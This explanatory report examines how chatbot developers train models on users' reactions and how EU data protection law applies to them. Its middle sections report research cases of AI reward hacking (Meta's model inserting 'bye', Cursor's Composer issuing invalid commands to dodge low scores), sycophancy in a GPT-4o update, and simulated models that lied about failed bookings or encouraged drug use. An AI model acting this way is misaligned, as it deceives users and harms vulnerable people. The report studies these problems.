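# Consent and Purpose Limits on Training AI Models with Users' Reactions in Chats

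## How reactions in a chat become training data

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from text how to write a reply word by word. Users praise a reply, complain about it, rephrase the question, lose patience or close the window, and a developer can use these reactions as a signal to train the model. This raises the legal question of whether a company may reuse for training what someone typed to get help, and the separate question of how the company ought to treat that person. The answers depend on what happens to a message after the user sends it.

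For example, a woman might write to a chatbot at night about her panic attacks. When it advises her to see a doctor, she answers, "You're useless, you sound like everyone else."

The company could use her answer to shape the next reply. The model processes the whole conversation before it writes each message, so her complaint affects what comes next without changing the model. The company could also use her answer to detect a crisis. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs a small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) on active conversations to detect signs of suicide or self-harm, and a match brings up a banner with helplines. Or the company could store the exchange, mark the advice to see a doctor as a failed reply, and train the model to give fewer replies like it. The first two uses serve her that night, while training changes what the chatbot later tells other people.

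Companies already separate these uses in their products. OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ* describes one setting for memory, which personalises replies, and another for model training. According to the FAQ, turning memory off does not disable certain safety features.

### Pretraining and alignment training

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that stops after "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's first guesses are close to random, but they improve as each round of training slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

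Alignment training, which makes up much of what developers call post-training, teaches a model that already predicts text well to behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them using reward signals, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. Paid workers make some of the judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models mentions workers who select the responses they prefer.

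Each stage would use the woman's answer differently. In pretraining, the model would learn to predict its seven English words and might pick up something about how exasperated people write. In alignment training, the answer would serve as a judgment of the message before it, and training would change how likely the model is to send that message.

### Explicit feedback, implicit feedback and emotional reactions

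Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user knowingly gives on a reply, such as a thumbs-down. Users rarely give it. In the Meta AI chatbot, users can add a heart to a reply by pressing and holding it, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

Implicit feedback is a judgement that the developer infers from behaviour the user did not offer as a rating. Someone who receives a chart and writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" wants a label, but the request also implies that the first chart was inadequate. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), the source of this example, sorts such messages into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying that the reply was wrong, saying so and explaining how to fix it, and asking for missing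 information. Actions without words can also be feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats copying a reply as a proxy for the user's unobserved preference. Users copy a reply only if they like it and also bother to act, so the lack of a copy is weak evidence that the user disliked the reply.

An emotional reaction is implicit feedback in which the user's words, voice or face show a feeling about a reply or about their situation. For example, a user who writes "You're useless, you sound like everyone else" may be judging the advice, exhausted after several bad nights, or both, and the text alone doesn't show which. Researchers regard feelings as usable material. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a project at Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) list frustration and emotional tone among the signals that conversations contain.

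Papers differ in what they call an implicit signal. Han and colleagues apply the term to the heart reaction, although users add it on purpose. For consent, the useful distinction is whether the user knew she was judging a reply.

### From the chat log to the changed model

Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days otherwise. If a user presses a thumbs button, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to train on the entire conversation, as stated in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A thumbs-down from the woman would therefore include everything she had written about her panic attacks in that conversation. A company's default settings and the user's choices determine which chats it may use without a rating.

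Before using a chat for training, Anthropic removes its link to the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to the company's help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets. Authorised OpenAI staff can also view chats to improve the company's models, unless the user has opted out.

Companies publish little about the steps after that, but academic researchers have described the whole process. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) started with WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users shared their logs in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They kept only English and Chinese chats, and removed trivial questions, very short messages, histories of more than 20 turns, and chats that involved images or outside tools. These filters all concern whether a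 conversation is usable as data, and none checks for mentions of health or distress.

Peng and colleagues then labelled each reaction by having another language model infer, from the user's latest message and the exchange before it, how satisfied the user was with the previous reply. In a trial on 10,000 exchanges, the model labelled about 82% of the follow-up messages as having no clear judgement, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The full procedure has five categories, ordered from lowest to highest satisfaction: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Its instructions place expressions of frustration in the lowest category, where the woman's answer would probably belong.

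A further check identifies complaints about the chatbot rightly refusing a dangerous request, and it corrected about 572 labels. It would not help here, because the chatbot gave her advice she did not want to hear rather than refusing a request. After dropping the neutral cases, the researchers had about 186,000 labelled exchanges.

Other labelling rules could treat her sentence differently. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that scores a result only when the user's reaction is a clear verdict on it, which excludes sarcasm, hedging and silence. The score is 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for a reply that missed one part of the request and 0 for wrong. The system might give the doctor's advice a 0 based on her outburst, or it might ignore the outburst. People can also do the labelling. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand before using a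 language model to label a larger set.

The label now has to become something a training program can use. Peng and colleagues turned their four remaining categories into scores from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction) and trained a reward model on them. A reward model is a model trained to predict which replies people prefer, whose scores developers then use to train the chatbot. This one takes a conversation and a candidate reply, which together make up $x$, and estimates the probability that the user's reaction $y$ would rank above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is

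$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1 \mid x) + P(y>2 \mid x) + P(y>3 \mid x).$$

If the three probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the reply would score 1.9. Enough exchanges like the woman's would teach the reward model to score "see a doctor" low in similar conversations.

Once trained, the reward model can score replies without further reactions from users. To train a chatbot with it, Peng and colleagues had the chatbot write eight replies to each of 20,000 prompts, scored them with the reward model, and took the best and the worst as the preferred and rejected replies. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The prompts came from a separate collection, so the reactions of WildChat users shaped answers to requests those users had never made.

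Han and colleagues used a similar method in a live product, training a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). The heart model had a weight of 0.1 in one version of the chatbot and 0.3 in another, and real users then talked to both. In a production system, a user's reaction is normally one of several influences, and the developer decides how much weight it gets.

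Some methods train more directly on complaints. Jin and colleagues have a model use the complaint to rewrite the reply that drew it. They discard the rewrite if a reward model rates it lower than the original. Otherwise, the rewrite becomes the preferred reply and the original the rejected one. For the woman, the rewrite might be a warmer message that still mentions a doctor, or one that leaves the doctor out. The researchers also summarise each user's preferences from past conversations into a "persona" and train with it attached.

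Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels and reward models altogether. Their program shows the model its own earlier reply twice, once with the conversation $x$ as it stood and once with the user's next message $o$ added as a hint. For each token $y_i$ of the reply (a word or part of a word) it calculates

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

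where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the token and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before it. A positive value strengthens the token and a negative value weakens it. Suppose that "doctor" had a probability of 0.3 at first and 0.1 once the model has her complaint in view. The value is then about −1.1, and training makes the word less likely in that place. No one has decided at any point that her message was negative. The researchers trained on some 14,000 WildChat conversations in this way. Their method does require a next message, so a user who leaves without a word contributes nothing for the final reply.

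At the end of every route, the developer tests the altered model and releases it, and everyone who uses the product gets the new behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the developers of the coding tool Cursor turned users' responses into reward signals and could release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. They tracked how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up, among other results.

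It is less clear how much of this already happens to emotional reactions in general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI has trained on thumbs ratings from ChatGPT, and Meta has trained on hearts. Han and colleagues mention the sentiment of a user's next message as another signal a developer could use, but they did not use it themselves. The published pipelines that treat frustration as rejection use public research logs. A developer could clearly process the woman's answer this way, but none of these accounts shows a large chatbot company doing so.

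### What the GDPR asks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data and has applied since May 2018. It binds organisations established in the EU and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An American chatbot company with European users therefore has to follow it.

Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude, the controller is normally the company that provides the chatbot. This changes when a business buys access to a model and uses it to handle its own customers' data. Anthropic, for example, says that the business is then the controller and Anthropic is a processor, which acts on the business's behalf.

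Every use of the woman's answer raises three separate questions:

1. Is it personal data? The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If a message falls outside that definition, the regulation does not apply to it.
2. Is the purpose allowed? Under the rule of purpose limitation, a controller that collected data for specified purposes may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. She wrote in order to get help, and training is something else.
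3. Is there a legal basis? The GDPR lists six grounds, and each use needs at least one. Consent is the best known. Another is legitimate interests, which allows processing without consent if it is necessary for a lawful interest that the person's own interests do not override. OpenAI relies on it for the personal information in its training data.

A company has to answer the second and third questions separately for each use. A sound basis for showing the woman a helpline does not also justify training on what she said.

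A lawful use of a user's data may still be unfair to her. The GDPR requires controllers to process data fairly, but a company could satisfy a regulator on every point and still use a chat from her worst night in a way she would have refused if asked. A company could also break the law through a defective privacy notice while doing nothing its users would mind.

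## What users' reactions teach a model, and where they mislead it

A company that relies on legitimate interests must show that the processing is necessary for its aim. Whether training on users' reactions is necessary depends on how much a model learns from them that it could not learn from deliberate ratings, paid workers or less revealing data. That varies with the kind of request. Someone who asks for a chart can see at once whether the axis has a label, so her reaction is good evidence about the reply. A reaction to advice about panic attacks is weaker evidence, because the user may not find out for weeks whether the advice was any good.

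### How one angry message changes a score

Many reward models learn from pairs of replies to the same request, with a label for the preferred one. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two replies into the probability that a person prefers reply A:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance. If reply A scores one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, its chance is 95%. Han and colleagues trained their helpfulness reward model with an objective based on this formula, using pairs that paid annotators had judged.

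Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1 to reply A, which tells the woman with panic attacks to see a doctor, and 0 to reply B, which comforts her without mentioning a doctor. These scores imply a 73% chance that A is preferred. She receives A and calls the chatbot useless. The developer's software treats this as a rejection and records B as the preferred reply. Training then reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$, which moves each score in proportion to how wrong the prediction was, here 0.73. With a step size of 0.1, A's score falls from 1 to 0.927 and B's rises from 0 to 0.073. The predicted chance that A is preferred drops from 73% to 70%, and eight such messages would make the scores about equal.

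A real reward model computes all scores from the same parameters instead of storing a separate score for each reply. One message among thousands therefore usually changes the scores much less than this, but any change also affects the scores of similar replies to other people.

Errors in reading users' emotional reactions do limited damage if they are random, but they can reverse the ranking of two responses if they lean in one direction. Say that users truly prefer A in 80 of 100 comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of $\ln(80/20) \approx 1.39$ points. If the software flips a random fifth of the labels, A still wins 68 to 32, and its lead shrinks to 0.75. Now suppose instead that half of the 80 users who preferred A sound upset about their panic attacks, and the software mistakes that for rejection of A. A then loses 40 to 60, its lead becomes −0.41, and more data with the same bias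 would only make the reward model's wrong estimate more precise.

### What developers have gained from reactions

Developers have good reasons to train models on users' reactions. Paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and Han and colleagues argue that the annotators' judgements may not match everyday users' priorities. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that, for coding tools, a developer can simulate a computer far more easily than they can simulate the person using it. Reactions also cost little to collect, because people produce them anyway. A paid rater who can check a reply about panic attacks for accuracy still can't tell whether it helped someone who was having one.

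Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the user messages after the first, though praise was rare. Of these conversations, 75 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection in which people mostly compare chatbots, and 34 came from WildChat. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

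These figures are probably high for chats in general. Liu and colleagues counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback, and they took their LMSYS conversations from a dataset of chats in which other researchers had already found feedback. By contrast, Peng and colleagues' labelling model classified most follow-up messages as containing no clear judgement.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether people complain mainly because a chatbot refuses to help. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies, and the share was about the same before complaints, before praise and in a random sample. Most complaints seem to follow a poor answer, as a developer would hope. Praise was less reassuring, because some of it came from users who had talked the chatbot into a harmful answer and were encouraging it to continue.

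This feedback is hard to detect automatically. When Liu and colleagues gave complete conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

The researchers then tested whether users' complaints can improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to users' original requests, with or without seeing the user's complaint, and trained two weaker open models on 20,000 conversations at a time. Training one of them, Vicuna-7B, on WildChat data raised its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, from 6.09 to 6.86 when the new replies used the complaints and to 6.38 when they did not. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, training on the replies that used complaints lowered its score from 26.0 to 23.4. This may be because a model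 trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows explicit instructions less closely.

The best WildBench result with that data, 28.7, came from training on new replies to randomly chosen requests, without using anyone's reactions. This counts against the claim that a developer needs the reactions. However, the gain came from copying a stronger model, which a company training the strongest model available can't do.

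Users' behaviour without words carries information too. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues recorded 59 paid workers who had consented to the study. Each worker picked a topic from Wikipedia, asked at least three questions about it, and either compared two chatbots' replies side by side or judged a single chatbot's replies one at a time. About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking.

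In the side-by-side tasks, a reward model that had only the text predicted the worker's preference 55% of the time, little better than chance. A model that also had the mouse and gaze data reached 64%. People tend to spend longer on a reply they like and read further into it. They also have to scroll through long replies, so the mouse roughly follows their reading.

The webcam contributed little of this, since the reward model still reached 63% without gaze data. Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences and had another model score the results from 1 to 10. The average score rose by 0.35 points with mouse data but no gaze data, by 0.19 with both, and by 0.12 with text alone. A developer would struggle to argue from these results that filming users' eyes is necessary. Mouse data has a drawback too, because this reward model, unlike one that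 judges text alone, needs a new recording for every reply it scores. The participants were also calm and reading about topics they had chosen, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people react in distress.

Two companies have published results from live products. At Meta, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to the ordinary chatbot or to one of the two heart-trained versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% in the version that gave hearts a small weight and by 28% in the version that gave them a larger one. Because hearts are rare, the 28% rise amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. But the two versions scored 4% and 16% lower on helpfulness, respectively.

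The replies mainly became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people were most emotionally involved. The heart model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped with the refusals, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to offset the problem.

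The training also produced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the larger weight wrote "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes to users who were not leaving. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, which would be a problem in a conversation with someone who has just mentioned panic attacks.

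Jackson and colleagues compared versions of the Composer model in Cursor's coding tool and found that training on live responses cut dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.1% and raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.3%. Reward hacking occurred here too. Because the developers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks because they are trying to get work done. This is plausible for code, since a programmer can run it and the company can check complaints against what happened to the edit, but there is no similar way to check a heart in a companionship chat.

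### What the anger is about

The woman who wrote "You're useless, you sound like everyone else" may have been angry about the panic attacks themselves, which no reply could have ended that night. If so, her message is almost no evidence about the quality of the advice, and the developer should not learn from it.

A user may react badly to good advice because she dreads following it. Training the model against that advice would then deprive other people of a good answer because one person disliked it.

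The chatbot may also have made a real mistake. If she had written ten minutes earlier that two doctors had already examined her, a reply telling her to see a doctor ignored what she had said, and her anger would be the correction a developer needs. These explanations can also overlap. "Like everyone else" suggests that she had heard the same stock phrase before, and a reply could avoid the phrase and still recommend a doctor.

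A label of "rejected" lowers the score of the doctor's advice by the same amount in every case. Liu and colleagues use finer categories to separate complaints that explain the mistake from those that do not, but these categories do not record whether an angry user was angry about the reply. The researchers also assume that feedback concerns the latest reply, but acknowledge that a user may have an earlier one in mind.

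Kleine Buening and colleagues' method trains a model on the user's next message without labelling it. Messages unrelated to the model's reply have little effect on training. If someone asks for an email and then asks for 27 times 4, for example, the second request barely changes how the model writes emails. This safeguard probably wouldn't filter out the woman's outburst, because she was responding directly to the chatbot's advice.

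A developer needs context to tell which of these explanations is right. Only the user's earlier messages would show whether she had already seen two doctors, and those messages also describe her health. Interpreting her anger more accurately therefore means processing more information about her. A company that kept only the last exchange would hold less sensitive material but would misinterpret more reactions.

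Users' politeness can mislead a model as badly as their anger. *Learning through Discernment* reports experiments in which small models shopped online for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that the users seemed to approve of. One version of the software that scored the reactions counted it as success when users politely gave up, and three of its five runs collapsed. A later version scored only clear verdicts. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed near the level reached by training on true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of a model that judges its own work.

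In another test, simulated customers could not see whether the model had completed their task. The software read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. The test used simulated people and very small models, but the problem does not depend on either, because a reaction cannot contain information that the user did not have. Even a perfect reader of emotions would learn only what the woman thought of the advice that night, and she does not yet know whether a doctor could help her.

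### When training rewards approval

Several studies suggest that users' reactions to unwelcome answers lean in one direction. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with a chatbot and another 198 use one for feedback on their emails. The chatbot had four versions, all built on the same underlying model. One put accuracy before agreement, two flattered the user to different degrees, and one had no special instructions.

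The researchers also tested each version against a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. The version told to be accurate got 82% of answers right, the one without instructions 60%, and the strongly flattering one 9%. Yet people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the one without instructions. That version already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time in another test, so people may rate a model lower for disagreeing without rating it higher for extra flattery. The finished emails were about equally good in every group, so the accurate version's lower ratings did not reflect worse help.

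Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had more trust in the ability and integrity of a flattering model, although it could make their judgement worse. A developer should therefore expect too many complaints about correct but unwelcome advice, which may include "see a doctor". Companies can partly correct for differences in who gives feedback, but that would not remove a bias in what people approve of.

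OpenAI encountered this problem on a large scale in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. It did not measure the ratings' separate contribution. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

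Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had responded well. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after the release.

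OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other things, that weekend before it decided to withdraw the update. The same reactions can therefore be more useful for finding a fault than for training. A person who reads a complaint can ask what went wrong and look for other evidence, whereas a reward signal only makes disliked replies less likely.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced a more extreme version of the problem in simulation the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they repeatedly trained small open models on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one experiment, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model reported the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

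In another experiment, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, and some rewarded replies that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from information about their character. It encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Two remedies had limited success. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour fell only a little. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking chatbot's lies about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of the trip. The manipulative models often scored about the same as the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a company that looked only at average scores could miss the problem.

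The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice, so the experiments show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are or whether any company's product behaves this way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later analysed more than 500,000 real, rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. A classifier flagged conversations that might distort users' beliefs, or lead users to hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

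Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs with the chatbot's help. They were well below average where users had acted on its advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and showed signs of regret. Ratings seem to reflect such harm only once the user has noticed it. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) summarises research showing that users rarely notice sycophancy, and that models tuned to be warm become more sycophantic and less reliable. The Claude data is also limited because people chose whether to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

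Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies picks up this preference. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite harmful deference. Choosing by its scores did not substantially change the share of replies that encouraged such deference. From raw thumbs ratings, one would have expected a stronger pull towards them. Training on a broader set of goals may offset some of the bias in user approval, but it did not make this reward model favour replies that left people to make up their own minds.

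## When an emotional reaction counts as personal or sensitive data

The GDPR covers a user's reaction only if the reaction is personal data, and stricter rules apply if it reveals something about the user's health. A company would avoid the regulation if it trained only on reactions that could no longer be traced to anyone, so it has a reason to strip names and IDs from chats first. Whether that is enough depends on whether the company holds the message, the label its software inferred from the message, or the model it trained.

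### Why a message without a name is usually personal data

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable living person.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national privacy regulators agree on common positions, explained both conditions in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it opened for public consultation in July 2026. Under the draft, information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A medical record is about the patient. A car's service record is about the car, but it also relates to the mechanic if his employer uses it to judge his productivity. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes relates to the drivers if it also shows when they take breaks.

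Reactions easily meet the condition that personal data must relate to a person. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it. "You're useless, you sound like everyone else" is the woman's opinion of a reply, so it relates to her even though it is about the chatbot.

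According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. A description can do this without a name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit walking a dog" identifies someone if only one person is doing both. An account number can also identify someone, as can the combination of browser, screen size and time zone that a website uses to recognise a returning visitor. A chatbot company normally stores messages under an account, so it can identify the writer of almost every message it receives.

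The company must also consider indirect ways to identify a person, including through information that someone else holds, if anyone is reasonably likely to use them. Data counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, though it does not have to be zero.

### Removing the user's ID

Anonymisation changes data so that nobody concerned can still identify the people in it. Pseudonymisation is weaker because it replaces the identifying details, often with a code, but keeps the information needed to reverse this separately. The 2025 judgment dealt with pseudonymisation.

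In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and 2,855 responded. The SRB gave each comment a random code and passed 1,104 comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Neither Deloitte nor the SRB staff who assessed the comments had access to the database of names. Several participants complained that they had not been told their comments would be shared with Deloitte.

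The CJEU held that the comments were still personal data for the SRB, because the SRB could match the codes to the names. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte could not undo the coding or identify the writers by other means, such as checking the comments against other data. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and the SRB knew who everyone was at that point.

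The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's. The Court sent the dispute back to a lower court, where both parties dropped it, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*. As a result, no court decided whether Deloitte could in fact have identified anyone.

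If a company removes user IDs from a chat before training, as Anthropic does, the copy normally remains personal data for that company as long as it still has the original under the user's account. The company can find the author by searching the original chats for the same words. This holds even if the training team cannot see the accounts, since the SRB had separated its staff in much the same way and the data was still personal data for it.

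Chats stripped of identifiers are still personal data when a company sends them to a labelling contractor, because the EDPB assesses data from the controller's perspective when another firm processes it on the controller's behalf. The chats might be anonymous for an independent university that chose its own research questions and could not identify the users. They would become personal data again if the university passed them to someone who could.

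### Three tests for a conversation with the names removed

Suppose the company also deletes the woman's account and the original chat but keeps one copy of the conversation without her name. In that copy, she calls the chatbot useless after writing that she is a night nurse on a children's ward in Ghent, that her panic attacks began after a tram accident in March, and that two doctors have already examined her.

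The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing such data. The first, No Record Isolation, requires that the data contain no unique combination of details relating to one individual. The more details a record has, the more likely it is to be unique, and a long conversation in someone's own words almost always will be, so her conversation fails this criterion.

*The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, by the law firm William Fry, explains that under the No Linkage criterion, nobody should be able to connect a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same person in another dataset. The woman's conversation fails if she told the same story on a forum, or if a local newspaper named the people hurt in the accident. The EDPB suggests that answers to an opinion survey would probably pass if they include no demographic details. A complaint on its own is fairly similar to such an answer.

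The third criterion, No Inference, rules out conclusions that are both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person, and meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and comes from the data itself rather than from general knowledge. The conversation fails this criterion as well, because a colleague who recognised the nurse would learn that she has panic attacks.

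Data that passes all three tests is safely anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the company then has to consider who might get hold of it and what they could do with it. The EDPB's examples include rogue employees, colleagues, friends and hackers. A company should not assume that nobody would be motivated to try, and a contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal ban. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make it cheaper to search for the information needed to identify someone.

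This further step can still end in the company's favour. In one of the draft's examples, a research institute with strong security concludes that nobody likely to see its table of patients would also know who was in it. The same argument is harder to make for free text, because writers may include details that identify them.

Larger datasets are harder to anonymise because the EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the anonymisation works for everyone in it. Otherwise, the whole set counts as personal data unless the company handles the anonymous and identifiable parts separately. In a collection as large as the 186,000 exchanges that Peng and colleagues labelled, a few detailed life stories would be enough to make the whole set personal data.

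A company could keep only the sentence "You're useless, you sound like everyone else" and delete the rest of the chat. Thousands of people might have written that sentence, so it would probably pass all three tests. But the details that identify a person are often the ones that explain their reaction. Without them, nobody could tell which advice the woman was rejecting or why, so the sentence would be of very little use as training data.

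Anonymising a chat is itself a use of personal data, so it needs a legal basis. If the chat contains health data, anonymising it also requires an exception to the ban on processing such data. The EDPB warns companies not to describe data as "de-identified" if people can still be identified from it.

### The label and the trained model

The label "frustrated" is personal data as long as it is stored with the woman's message or account, because it describes her even though she did not write it. The CJEU found in an earlier case, which it relied on in 2025, that an examiner's comments on an exam paper related to both the candidate and the examiner, whose opinion they expressed. By the same logic, a label assigned by a paid worker relates to both the user and the worker. A wrong label still relates to the user. A score of 0 for the reply also relates to her if the company files it with her conversation.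 A "persona" of the kind that Jin and colleagues built relates to the user even more clearly, since its purpose is to make the chatbot treat one user differently from others.

A trained model is harder to classify because it consists of parameters rather than stored messages, and most of what it learns from a reaction is general. But models can memorise parts of their training data, and people can sometimes extract information about an individual with the right prompt, so the EDPB applies its three tests to models.

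One way to check whether a model contains information relating to the woman is to compare $A(D)$, the model trained on the full data $D$, with $A(D')$, the model trained on the same data without her conversation. If someone can draw a conclusion about her from $A(D)$ but not from $A(D')$, then $A(D)$ contains information relating to her. A conclusion that can be drawn from both models does not depend on her data. Differential privacy, which limits how far any one person's data can change the result, builds on the same comparison.

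A chatbot that learned from thousands of complaints to phrase "see a doctor" more gently would probably have learned this without the nurse's complaint. The EDPB takes a similar view of a bank that learns from old loans that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. The bank can apply this pattern to a new customer without making the old loan data personal. It would be different if the chatbot, given "night nurse in Ghent" and "tram accident", mentioned the nurse's panic attacks unprompted.

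Knowing that a person was in the training data can itself reveal something sensitive. If a company trained a reward model only on chats with people in distress, anyone who could show that the nurse's chat was among them would learn something about her health. A reward model can therefore pose a risk even though it outputs only a number and cannot reproduce her words.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) acknowledge that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a model after training. A company therefore has to determine whether users' emotional reactions count as personal or sensitive data before it trains on them.

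### When a reaction reveals health

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies. The list covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, health, sex life and sexual orientation, but not emotion. Anger or delight is ordinary personal data unless it reveals something on the list, most likely health, which includes mental health.

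Data can reveal sensitive information indirectly. In 2022, in case C-184/20, the CJEU considered a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online. They could name a spouse or partner, and a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation from the name. The Court held that publishing the declarations was processing of sensitive data, even though they did not state anyone's orientation.

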